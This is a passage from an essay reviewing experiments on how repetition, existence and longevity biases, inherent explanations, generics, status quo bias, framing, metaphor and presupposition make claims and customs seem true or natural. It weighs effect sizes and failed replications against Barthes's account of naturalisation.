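| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
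| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Paraphrase the second time | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Cue at first reading that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

Repetition may have a weaker effect on headlines because people have more information to judge them by. In the first experiment of *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020), people rated true headlines half a point higher than false ones on a four-point scale, but repeated headlines only 0.09 points higher than new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of social media may also make readers more wary. An August 2026 experiment in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026) is evidence against this. In it, 165 people saw obscure trivia laid out as Instagram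 posts. The odds that someone would call a post true were almost seven times as high if they had read the statement a few minutes earlier, and showing like counts did not weaken the effect. The content of headlines therefore seems to protect people more than the format does.

The paraphrase result does not settle Barthes's hunch that varied repetition works better than a litany. The average effect is higher for paraphrases, but it comes from only 16 results, and the difference could be due to chance once Ye and colleagues allow for other features of the studies. Repetition clearly works without identical wording, which matters now that AI systems can reword a claim endlessly. Barthes also had much more variation in mind than paraphrase, such as different pictures of the empire that have no sentence in common.

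Cues that a statement is false can reverse the effect, so that people rate repeated statements as less true than new ones. Correcting people after they had read the whole list worked best. Telling them that a source was unreliable, or beginning the statement with words such as "it is unlikely that", also helped. Labelling the statement as false or disputed made no reliable difference. These comparisons rest on very few results, with only five for labels. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference either.

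### More repetitions and longer delays

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement more than once before judging it. Their 0.37 is therefore the effect of a single earlier exposure, which is far less repetition than advertisers and politicians use.

Hassan and Barber showed 57 young American adults obscure facts 1, 9, 18 or 27 times each during a session of about an hour. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these facts and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. New facts averaged 3.64, and facts shown once averaged 4.26. Facts shown 9, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first showing therefore raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61.

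A logarithmic curve fitted these ratings better than a straight line. On such a curve, each doubling of exposures raises the rating by roughly the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 exposures adds about as much as going from 1 to 2. The curve never stops rising, but after nine exposures the differences in ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

A real campaign might do better than this curve suggests, because advertisers spread repetitions over months or years. Hassan and Barber's participants saw them all in one long, dull session, and *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites evidence that repetitions work better when spaced out. But a campaign might also do worse, because people sometimes react against heavy repetition once they see it as an attempt to persuade them.

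The effect of a single exposure fades considerably over a month. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had British participants sort trivia statements by topic, then tested them immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, using a different set of statements each time. Among the 567 people analysed, repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale at first, then by 0.39, 0.27 and 0.14. Earlier reviews had found no such decline, but they mostly compared separate studies with different materials, while Henderson and colleagues followed the same people.

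The effect of repetition on judgements of truth shrank with time, at least for trivia that people had read once in an experiment. This fits poorly with one explanation of how a message could become separated from its author. Some psychologists have proposed that people remember a statement but forget where they read it, and then credit it to a better source, which would make the effect grow with time. If repetition helps to keep an idea in place for decades, people probably have to keep encountering the idea.

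### Claims that people have reason to reject

Trivia is an easy case, because few people care about facts such as how long a giraffe is pregnant. Repetition would matter more if it also made claims seem truer when people find them absurd or when they conflict with people's convictions.

In 2023 Jérémy Béna and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in conspiracy theories, but only about a quarter as much as it raised belief in trivia. But their conspiracy theories were also less plausible than their trivia, and repetition has less effect on statements people are already sure are false. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, reran the experiment with 296 Americans after matching the two kinds of statement for plausibility and registering their hypothesis and analysis in advance. On a six-point scale, repetition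 raised the average truth rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition affects both similarly. The evidence for this is weak, because their study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, and an unplanned second analysis found a slightly larger effect for trivia. They do show that repetition made conspiracy theories seem a little less false, though on average people still leaned towards rejecting them.

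Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested whether repetition makes claims seem truer even when they contradict people's views. Participants read a mixture of claims about climate and weather, spent 15 minutes on other tasks and then rated the truth of repeated and new claims from 1 to 6. In the second experiment, 110 people who accepted climate science gave new sceptical claims an average of 3.18, and sceptical claims they had read once before an average of 3.78. The second figure was about as high as the 3.70 they gave new claims that agreed with climate scientists.

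The effect also appeared among the 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "alarmed" about climate change, whose ratings of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50. But this is a small group, and the second experiment used only eight climate claims. Jiang and colleagues also excluded 77 of the 197 people who completed it, mostly for failing a check meant to catch bots. The delay was only 15 minutes, so it is unclear whether someone with strong views would still be affected a week later. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply dismiss whatever conflicts with their beliefs.

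### Judging truth at the first reading

Labelling a source as biased should help if people are vulnerable because they don't notice the bias. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, each with more than 500 German participants, reported in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*.

They wrote claims about products from invented brands, choosing ones that sounded equally likely to come from an advertisement or a scientific study. In the first experiment, each participant read 60 claims, spending at least five seconds on each. Some claims appeared in a red frame labelled "Advertising", some in a blue frame labelled "Study", and some with no source. Advertising made up 60% of the claims for half the participants and 20% for the other half. After about a minute of arithmetic, everyone rated the truth of the 60 old claims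 and 60 new ones, now without labels.

People rated the old claims as truer, even those labelled as advertising. These scored slightly lower than the other old claims, but the difference could have been due to chance. Whether people had seen mostly advertising or mostly science also made no difference. In an earlier study with a similar set-up, people did use the proportion of advertising when guessing where a claim came from, so they had this information but didn't use it when judging truth.

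The second experiment was identical except that people rated the truth of each claim when they first read it. This time old and new claims received about the same ratings, so the illusory truth effect disappeared. Claims labelled as advertising now scored slightly but significantly lower than other old claims. Bell and colleagues think people who judge a claim store a mental tag with it, such as "true" or "false", and sometimes retrieve the tag when they see the claim again.

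Participants may instead have simply tried to repeat their earlier answers, since they used the same kind of scale twice within a short time. Calvillo and Smelter's work on headlines makes this less likely to be the full explanation. They used a six-point scale for the first judgement and a four-point scale for the second, and still found the usual effect in people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not in people who had first rated their truth.

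It is also unclear how much people need to know for this to work. Calvillo and Smelter describe experiments by Nadia Brashier and colleagues in which judging truth at the first reading removed the effect only when people knew enough to recognise the false statements. But the effect also disappeared with Bell and colleagues' invented brands, which nobody could have known anything about. Perhaps people with relevant knowledge can keep rejecting a false claim, while a guess helps only as long as people remember making it.

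The protection doesn't last long. Ye and colleagues report that it disappears after about two days. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder had people judge statements at first reading, then tested the same people after ten minutes and again after a week. They found no effect of repetition at ten minutes and a clear one at a week. The original 1977 experiment is consistent with this. Its participants judged the truth of every statement in every session, yet their ratings of the repeated statements rose across sessions held weeks apart.

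### Does repetition bypass evaluation?

Two of the ways of bypassing deliberate evaluation seem to be involved here. When people first read a statement, they usually take it in without checking it. Later, when a researcher asks whether it is true, they try to evaluate it, but its familiarity makes them more likely to judge it true.

More effort when judging a statement doesn't seem to reduce the effect of repetition much. Ye and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect between studies that gave people five seconds to answer and studies with no time limit, and they cite work in which it persisted even when people had an incentive to be accurate. Bowes and Fazio gave participants puzzles that measure the tendency to override a tempting wrong answer. People who did well were less inclined to believe the statements in general, but repetition affected them as much as it affected everyone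 else. Zajdler and Schnuerch report that repetition affects professional fact-checkers too.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. The participants knew enough to reject these statements but didn't fully use that knowledge, which is fairly direct evidence that repetition can bypass critical evaluation.

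Relying on familiarity can still be sensible. Zajdler and Schnuerch point out that people generally encounter a true statement more often than any one of its many possible false alternatives. Someone guessing how long giraffes are pregnant has little other information to use. Researchers deliberately choose statements that people cannot judge, so most of these experiments show what happens when people have almost nothing to evaluate. Familiarity still bypasses critical evaluation in such cases, but it mostly takes the place of reasons that people lack. The headline studies suggest that it has much less influence when people have other grounds for judging. Relying on familiarity is most likely to mislead people when a statement is common because somebody profits from repeating it, and Bell and colleagues' first experiment suggests that people make little allowance for that.

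### Statements and concepts

Repeating the statement "Diamonds are rare" would probably make it more believable. It is harder to test whether repetition does the same for the idea that an engagement calls for a ring, because that idea is less a claim about the world than a way of organising part of life. People can also be certain that a week has seven days without thinking its length is natural.

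None of these experiments measured signs of naturalisation, such as whether people can name alternatives. The closest result comes from Stump and colleagues, who found that repetition makes people more confident in their judgements as well as more likely to answer "true". Bowes and Fazio note that repetition also makes wrongdoing seem less unethical.

The time scales also differ. The longest delay in the experiments described here was a month, after a single exposure, whereas the diamond campaign ran for decades.

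The result is also hard to extend to concepts that everyone takes for granted. Lesche and Stump note that the effect appears reliably only when people judge familiar and unfamiliar statements together, probably because they notice how easy a statement feels compared with the others. When people meet a concept everywhere, they may have nothing unfamiliar to compare it with. Familiarity could still matter when somebody proposes an alternative, since the alternative would feel strange. For example, a couple who heard for the first time of an engagement without a ring might find the idea implausible partly because it was unfamiliar. An experiment to test this would have to compare whole arrangements rather than sentences.

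Readers who judge truth at the first reading also need a stated claim to judge. They could check every statement in an advertisement and still accept what it leaves unstated.

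## Why does what is familiar come to seem right and inevitable?

Psychologists have proposed several ways in which familiarity with something might lead people to think it is how things are and should be. They have mostly tested each one separately, often without showing participants anything repeatedly.

### Existence and longevity

In 2009 the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall proposed that people have an existence bias, meaning that they treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good. In one experiment, students read about two versions of a university degree requirement. Some believed the first version was in force and the second was under consideration, and the rest believed the opposite. Students tended to prefer whichever version they thought was in force.

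In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) adapted this design for 90 students and found no such preference. But it did appear when they asked 130 students in Arkansas about a law on billboards. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers favoured billboards, students who believed the city allowed them averaged 5.65 and students who believed it banned them averaged 4.73, a difference of about 0.43 SD. The bias seems real but not very dependable.

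Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall also proposed a longevity bias, a tendency to think better of things the longer they have existed. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes an experiment in which everyone tasted the same chocolate. Half the tasters were told that the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half were told 73, and the second group rated the chocolate higher. When asked for their reasons, people mentioned taste, texture, sweetness and smell, but nobody mentioned the brand's age.

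The chocolate is a better test than some of the other objects in the series. According to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students viewed acupuncture more favorably the older they believed it to be, from 250 to 2,000 years. But they could reasonably have assumed that a useless treatment would have died out. People who have just eaten chocolate have much less need to judge it by its age, although expecting it to be good may have changed how it tasted.

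Some people are more prone to these biases than others. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people's tendency to equate age with goodness predicts how legitimate they think inequality is.

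### Why roses seem the obvious flower

The psychologists Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon propose that existing customs seem to make sense because people explain patterns by the inherent features of the things in them. They call this mental shortcut the inherence heuristic.

Suppose someone wonders why people give roses on Valentine's Day. The beauty and scent of roses come to mind sooner than facts about florists or the holiday's history. The person builds an explanation from these first thoughts, finds it plausible and stops looking. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences*, say that the custom has more to do with trade. Once the holiday became popular, businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder Februaries.

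If people explain the custom of giving roses by saying that roses are beautiful, the custom seems almost inevitable, and they can easily conclude that people ought to give roses. This reasoning is weak because tulips are beautiful too. Tworek and Cimpian think people rarely notice the weakness because they form quick explanations using only what is already in mind, and so consider too few alternatives.

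Tworek and Cimpian tested this account in five studies. In the first, 122 American adults read factual passages about common habits, including one reporting that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether things should be that way. They also rated inherent explanations of other customs, such as the idea that toothpaste contains mint because the tingling makes teeth feel clean. People who rated these explanations more highly were more likely to approve of the habits (r = 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Differences in education, intelligence and political views did not explain the link.

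These people might simply have been agreeing with everything, so the second study had 112 adults judge both common behaviour, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, and uncommon behaviour, such as giving sweaters. Adults who more strongly preferred inherent explanations approved more of the common behaviour, but not of the uncommon behaviour. A preregistered replication with 168 people found the same pattern, but a further study, in which the two kinds of behaviour differed less in how common they were, did not. The third study found that preferring inherent explanations was also linked to approving of common behaviour in 80 children aged four to seven (r = 0.45).

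The last two studies tested cause and effect by changing people's explanations. In the fourth, half of 267 adults rated forceful statements that gave outside causes for customs, for example that people give flowers because florists market them well. The other half rated similar statements without an explanation. The first group then approved slightly less of habits such as eating pizza and driving to work (d = 0.27). In earlier research, the same method also made people trust their gut instincts less, so general scepticism may account for some of this effect.

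In the fifth study, 48 children heard explanations of six familiar facts. Three of the explanations were inherent and three were historical. For example, some children heard that brides wear white because white is really bright, and others heard that an important queen wore white and everyone copied her. After a historical explanation, children were less likely than after an inherent one to think that a fact could never change (d = 0.25) or that it was how things should be (d = 0.36). These small effects are consistent with Barthes's argument that a custom looks natural once people forget its history. However, the children answered right after each explanation, so the effects may not have lasted.

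Tworek and Cimpian's theory suggests how repetition could help make a custom seem right. "A Diamond Is Forever" gives people an inherent reason for diamond rings, and hearing the line often should make that reason the first to come to mind. Tworek and Cimpian didn't repeat any messages, so testing this would take another experiment.

### Boys like trucks

Language can also encourage inherent explanations. Linguists call "Boys like trucks" a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many members it applies to. A boy who prefers dolls doesn't refute it, since people who use generics allow for exceptions. The sentence also suggests that liking trucks is part of being a boy, when the cause might be the toys parents buy.

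In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested whether generics lead people to believe that a group has a fixed nature. They made a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies, who varied in sex, race and age so they did not look like a natural group. Some four-year-olds heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others saw the same pictures but heard only about individuals, as in "this Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Children who heard the generics were more likely to treat the traits as inborn, for example by expecting a Zarpie's baby to develop those traits even if someone else raised it. Adults responded in much the same way.

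In a further experiment, the researchers tested the reverse effect by leading some parents to think of Zarpies as a fundamentally distinct kind of people. These parents used more generics when they discussed the book with their children. A belief in fixed natures could therefore pass from parents to children without anyone stating it.

Zarpies are an easy case because they are made up, so children have no experience of them to check against what they hear. A child who hears that boys like trucks knows some boys, and may know several who don't like trucks.

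### Higher standards for change

One sign of naturalisation is that people expect more justification for changing an arrangement than for keeping it. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen measured this in their 2024 experiments. In the first, students considered whether a degree should require 32 or 38 credit hours in the main subject. They rated how many reasons the university would need for each option, and how strong those reasons would need to be. On a nine-point scale, their ratings averaged 6.36 when an option was a change and 5.34 when it was already in force.

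This gap could mean that people demand more of the new option or less of the old one. To test this, a third group judged the same two options for a new degree that had no existing rule. Their average was 5.56, close to the standard for keeping a rule, so students seem to have set a higher standard for changing one. Across seven samples with 535 people, the two standards differed by an average of d = 0.69.

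These students had learned which rule was in force only minutes earlier, and nobody had repeated it to them. People set a higher standard for changing almost anything they believe is established than for keeping it, so that higher standard is weak evidence by itself that a custom has come to seem natural. A much larger gap than usual between the two standards for a particular custom would be stronger evidence.

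In the second experiment, students read about two candidates for a city council, one of them labelled at random as the incumbent, and picked five questions they wanted answered from a list of twelve. On average they asked 2.9 questions about the challenger and 2.1 about the incumbent. Across five samples with 285 people, the tendency to ask more about the alternative was large (d = 1.17). But people did not tend to pick flattering questions about the existing option and damaging ones about its rival (d = 0.03), as they would have if they only wanted to confirm a preference.

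So people did evaluate, but they focused more on the challenger than on the incumbent. They were fairly even-handed in one respect, because they wanted to know the challenger's strengths as well as its weaknesses. In a debate about marrying without a ring, people might likewise think hard about what could go wrong and never ask what the ring is for.

A higher standard also changes what people conclude from evidence. In the billboard experiment, students read mixed evidence in a way that favoured whichever law was in force. They saw a table of eight findings. When four findings supported the existing law and two opposed it, students rated the case for keeping it at 6.23 out of 9. When four supported changing the law and two opposed change, students rated the case for change at only 5.28, which was not reliably higher than their rating of the case for leaving the law alone.

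Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen studied only American students and did not register their plans in advance. Andersson, McGowan and colleagues (2023) did register theirs for *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, a study of 800 people who were representative of the Irish population. Half read about a town where the main street already gave walkers and cyclists priority over cars. The others read about a plan for such a street, and liked it less than the first group liked the existing one. This difference was larger than the difference associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver.

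People who read about the plan also looked first at its possible drawbacks, such as harm to businesses and the time construction would take. Andersson and colleagues suggest that people first ask what could go wrong with a plan, but ask what is good or bad about something that already exists, and that this first question influences their opinion most. Opinions of the layout improved after people read more, especially among those who read about the plan, so further evaluation helped the alternative.

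The comparison is somewhat confounded, because only the people who read about the plan learned that the town would lose two-way traffic and car parking spaces, and because only the plan still involved the real cost of construction. A scale of general resistance to change did not predict the bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 finding that the bias depends on how much a person resists change.

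### Repeated wrongdoing

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people judged misdeeds, including business scandals, sharing fake news and everyday offences, less harshly if they had already read about them. Repetition seems to have this effect partly by dulling people's anger. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion. It is therefore easier to counteract in moral judgements than in judgements of truth, where extra effort at the time of judging makes little difference.

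In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested this outside the laboratory. For 15 days they texted headlines to 607 Americans, including eight false ones about companies behaving badly, for example by harming animals to make cosmetics. Each false headline arrived between one and fifteen times. On day 16, participants rated these headlines and eight new ones from 0 to 100 for how unethical the behavior was and how likely the headline was to be true. They rated the repeated misdeeds as less unethical than the new ones (79.4 compared with 80.9) and the repeated headlines as more likely to be true (51.1 compared with 47.3).

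Condemnation dropped by dz = 0.12, about half the 0.25 found in similar laboratory experiments. The measure dz is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. It can be much larger than d when people who rate one set of items highly also rate the other highly. Extra repetitions lowered condemnation further, but by less each time.

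Fading anger statistically accounted for most of the drop, and a smaller part came from people thinking that the repeated misdeeds were less unusual. The second result may matter more for naturalisation, because it suggests that people mistakenly think something is common because they have often read about it. If so, repetition could make a custom seem established, and people would then demand more justification for changing it.

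Repetition also affects generics about real groups. In *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), Americans saw flattering stereotypes such as "Women are nurturing" for two seconds each. In two experiments, they then rated these as truer than stereotypes they had not just seen (dz = 0.37 and 0.30). Another 90 participants first read about the harm that stereotypes do, then rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group it described. They rated repeated stereotypes as slightly less wrong to apply, with an average of 42.1 out of 100 compared with 44.2 for the others (dz = −0.27).

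That difference of two points is only about 0.13 of the usual spread of scores, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. But participants had probably heard these stereotypes all their lives, so it is surprising that two more seconds made any difference.

Neither study shows that repetition makes anything seem inevitable. People still strongly condemned the corporate misdeeds after fifteen texts, and the researchers did not ask whether companies could behave differently. Of the experiments described here, only Tworek and Cimpian's studies of children measured whether participants thought an arrangement could change, and those studies did not involve repetition.

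### When what has lasted deserves trust

A rival explanation is that people are right to give some credit to what has lasted. When the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, pointing out that marriage between men and women had existed for millennia among peoples as different as the Han Chinese and the Aztecs. Tworek and Cimpian use this as a possible example of inferring "ought" from "is", but acknowledge that Roberts may have meant something closer to the philosopher Edmund Burke's argument that an institution passes a test by surviving for a long time.

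The experiments can't easily rule out this reading. The researchers assigned the existing rule at random, but the participants didn't know that. A student who believed that a university had long required 32 hours could reasonably assume that somebody had chosen the number for a reason and that people would have noticed any serious problem. Switching also takes time and money, so keeping the current law can be sensible when the evidence is evenly balanced. The d of 0.69 measures how much more people demand of change, and some of that extra demand may be justified.

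It makes most sense to trust an arrangement because it has lasted when people could have abandoned it if it had failed them. A chocolate brand that nobody likes goes out of business. But slavery lasted for thousands of years because the people it harmed had no power to end it, so its age is no evidence that it was good. Even a sound custom can remain in place after the conditions that made it useful have gone.

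The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the Reversal Test to check for bias, and *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* applies it to drugs that improve thinking. The test works for anything that can go up or down. For example, someone who opposes raising a degree requirement from 32 hours to 38 would consider whether lowering it to 26 would be an improvement. If that also seems wrong, the person needs a reason to think 32 is about right. A timetable built around 32 hours could be a good reason, but "we have always done it this way" is not enough unless earlier generations had tried other numbers.

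Burke's argument also depends on the custom being old and widespread. People often judge a custom's age and reach by how familiar it feels, but an advertiser can make a new custom familiar within a few years.

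## How can content influence people without stating a claim they could reject?

Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it protects people against the effect of repetition for a day or two, but this only works if there is a statement to judge. A news report can be accurate and still mention only one side of a dispute, and a question such as "Have you chosen the ring yet?" makes no claim. Framing, metaphor, presupposition and storytelling can all influence people without stating a claim they could reject, though the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

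### Framing

In a standard definition of framing from 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman said that writers frame an issue when they select parts of it and make them "more salient", or easier to notice, than the rest. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it.

A television report about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally in a small town can focus on the Klan's right to free speech or on the risk of violence. Either report can be accurate without taking a position on whether the town should allow the rally. In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people reports like these, and those who saw the free-speech version were more willing to let the Klan hold the rally.

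This is emphasis framing, because the two reports draw attention to different facts. In equivalency framing, only the wording changes. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people rated ground beef as less greasy and better tasting when the label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat", even if they had just tasted it. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. 72% chose the certain programme when told it would save 200 people, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same result.

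Equivalency framing gives the cleaner test, since everyone has the same facts. A meta-analysis of choices involving risk put the average effect at d = 0.52. Another found 0.50 for moral judgements, but that fell to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for unpublished studies. Wording can also change what people do. In a field study of a finance app, four times as many users joined a savings programme when the deposits were described as a small daily sum instead of a larger monthly one. In health campaigns, though, describing the benefits of a precaution works hardly any better than describing the harms of neglecting it (r = 0.03).

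Many of these experiments used products or invented emergencies. The political scientist Amy Lerman tested real social problems and found that people consistently evaluated a problem differently depending on whether the same information about its prevalence was framed negatively or positively.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on framing across politics. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames.

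In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined competition between opposing frames. They gave adults and students arguments about limiting urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied which side's frames people saw, how strong the frames were and how often they appeared. Competition changed the frames' effects but didn't eliminate them. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, while a strong frame had more influence than a weak one. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it.

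That seems to count against the idea that repetition makes concepts seem natural, but Chong and Druckman could repeat a frame only a few times, and they chose issues that people already knew were disputed. Hardly anybody publicly disputes a naturalised concept. The experiments with a single frame, which critics call unrealistic for elections, may therefore be the more realistic ones for something like the engagement ring.

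The main doubt is whether framing has much effect outside experiments. *The Impact of Media Framing in Complex Information Environments* (2025) tested this using a rare change in how *Bild*, the largest German tabloid, covered immigration. *Bild*'s emphasis on crime in its immigration stories rose by 42%. Surveys that followed the same people over time showed no effect on their attitudes to immigration, and the estimate was precise, so the null result was not simply due to too little data.

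Germans had presumably heard immigration linked with crime many times before *Bild* changed its coverage, and they had other sources of news. The study therefore can't show how years of such coverage had already affected readers. It does suggest that a newspaper gains little further influence by emphasizing a familiar frame more.

Researchers also disagree about whether framing bypasses evaluation. Druckman (2001) reviewed the early research and concluded that, apart from some isolated cases, citizens use frames competently. Flusberg and colleagues similarly regard framing effects as a sensible response, because logically equivalent wordings can communicate different things. A shopper who reads "75% lean" might infer, probably correctly, that the butcher considers the meat lean by ordinary standards.

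One study they review supports this view rather well. People read a news report about an alleged sexual assault, and the report described either the woman who made the accusation or the man who denied it as a victim. Readers generally gave more support to the person it called a victim. But the effect was significant only among readers who later mentioned the victim language as a reason for their opinion, so they had noticed the frame and treated it as evidence.

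Other effects are harder to explain by how people interpret a speaker's choices. People form a better impression of someone described as "compassionate, stubborn, and envious" than of someone described with the same three traits in reverse order. They still did so when researchers told them that a computer had put the traits in random order. They probably formed an impression from the first trait and fitted the others into it.

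### Metaphor

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and people may apply what they know about the second thing to the first without deciding to. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, had people read about rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

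Readers' proposals for reducing crime matched the metaphor used to describe it. People catch and cage a dangerous beast, but they fight an epidemic by finding its source and inoculating the population. In the first experiment, more than 70% of participants who read crime described as a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with about 55% of those who read it described as a virus. The virus group was more inclined to suggest social reforms, such as better schools.

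Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe this influence as covert. When they asked people what had affected their decision, people cited the more substantial information, often the statistics, and not the metaphor. People who read different metaphors differed more in their answers than Democrats and Republicans did. However, Flusberg and colleagues report that in several versions of the experiment the metaphor affected only Democrats and Independents. Republicans preferred enforcement whichever metaphor they read, perhaps because they already had firmer opinions about crime.

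In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers published four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the text with no metaphor, because comparing only the beast and virus versions cannot show whether the beast metaphor makes readers tougher on crime or the virus metaphor makes them more lenient. They also tried removing other figurative language that might have supported the main metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

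In two of the four experiments, Steen and colleagues asked for people's preferences both before and after they read the text. That could have encouraged people to stick to their first answer, but it wouldn't explain the results of the other two experiments. The original researchers later repeated their experiment with new participants and found the effect again. The effect seems to be fragile and to exist only under some conditions.

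The wider literature suggests that metaphors have a small average effect on persuasion. Flusberg and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that compared metaphors with literal language and found correlations with persuasion of 0.07 and 0.09 (d of roughly 0.14 and 0.18). A third, on political metaphors, covered nearly 35,000 participants and found d = 0.11, with a larger effect on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10). If this difference is real, metaphors change how people understand a problem more than what they want done about it, and that understanding matters most for naturalisation.

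In one experiment, people read about a man called Joe who had just been diagnosed with cancer. Some read that he faced a "battle" with the disease, and others that he was on a "journey" with it. Those who read about a battle agreed more with fatalistic statements, such as that someone who is meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. The battle metaphor, which most people use to encourage patients, had apparently made the disease seem more inevitable.

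Metaphors also work better when they continue through a text. In another experiment, people read that the two American parties were either fighting a battle or performing political theatre, then chose between two ways of improving Congress. When the options were worded plainly, the one that suited the metaphor had an advantage of 7.8 percentage points. When the options continued the metaphor, with phrases about a truce or closing the curtain, the advantage was 13.4 points. But an extreme metaphor can draw attention to itself. One message that described a "plague" of immigrants "swarming" into the country made readers more favourable to immigration.

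The oldest of the three meta-analyses found a far larger effect (r = 0.42) for a single, novel metaphor used early in a message about a familiar subject, which complicates the case for repetition. Old metaphors may have little effect in experiments because people no longer notice the comparison, or because everybody already thinks in their terms and one more reading changes nothing. If the second explanation is right, the most thoroughly naturalised metaphors would look the weakest in a laboratory, because the comparison group has also heard them all their lives.

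### Presupposition

A friend who asks an engaged couple "Have you chosen the ring yet?" presupposes that there will be a ring. An ordinary "no" doesn't reject this presupposition, because "We haven't chosen the ring yet" also takes the ring for granted. Linguists test for presuppositions by turning a sentence into a question or a denial, which cancels what the sentence asserts but leaves its presuppositions in place.

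In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis explained how hearers come to grant such content by comparing conversation to baseball. Both have a score that determines which moves are allowed, and in conversation the score includes whatever everyone is taking for granted. But a speaker who treats something as already agreed often gets it agreed by doing so, whereas a batter who walks to first base one pitch too early has just broken the rules. If the couple have never discussed a ring and answer "Not yet", the conversation can proceed as though the matter were settled.

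Lewis called this accommodation. It happens only within limits, and only if nobody objects. It is useful most of the time, because a man who says he has to collect his sister from the station shouldn't first have to establish that he has a sister.

Rae Langton and Caroline West applied the idea to pornography in 1999. Critics accused pornography of spreading falsehoods about women, although it rarely states anything about women in general. In one of their examples, a magazine story describes men raping a waitress and presents her as enjoying it. The story never states that women enjoy rape, but readers have to suppose something like that for it to make sense.

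Langton and West argue that fiction mixes invented events with background that the author offers as real. They are answering the objection that readers accept what a story presupposes only while reading, as they accept dragons in a fairy tale. A novel set in London invents its characters but usually gets the streets right, and a reader who has never been there may not know which details to believe. This is a philosophical argument that readers could pick up beliefs from what a story presupposes, and experiments would be needed to find out how many do.

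Elizabeth Loftus came close to testing this in a study published in 1975. Students watched a film of a car accident and answered questions about it. Half were asked how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, though the film contained no barn. A week later, about 17% of that half said they had seen a barn, compared with under 3% of the students whose question hadn't mentioned one.

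Psychologists have argued about whether leading questions like this one change people's memories or only their reports. People who can't remember may give whatever answer fits the question. Either way, some students had accepted the presupposition and were still relying on it a week later. But Flusberg and colleagues warn that researchers have not consistently replicated Loftus's related finding that people estimate higher speeds when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other.

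Loftus's question about the barn doesn't show whether people check presuppositions less than assertions, because she never asserted that there was a barn. The Moses illusion allows a better comparison. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though they know it was Noah. In 1988 Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo had people judge whether sentences about the Ark were true, and varied which part the sentence presupposed. People caught the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". The second sentence presupposes that Moses took the animals and asserts only the number.

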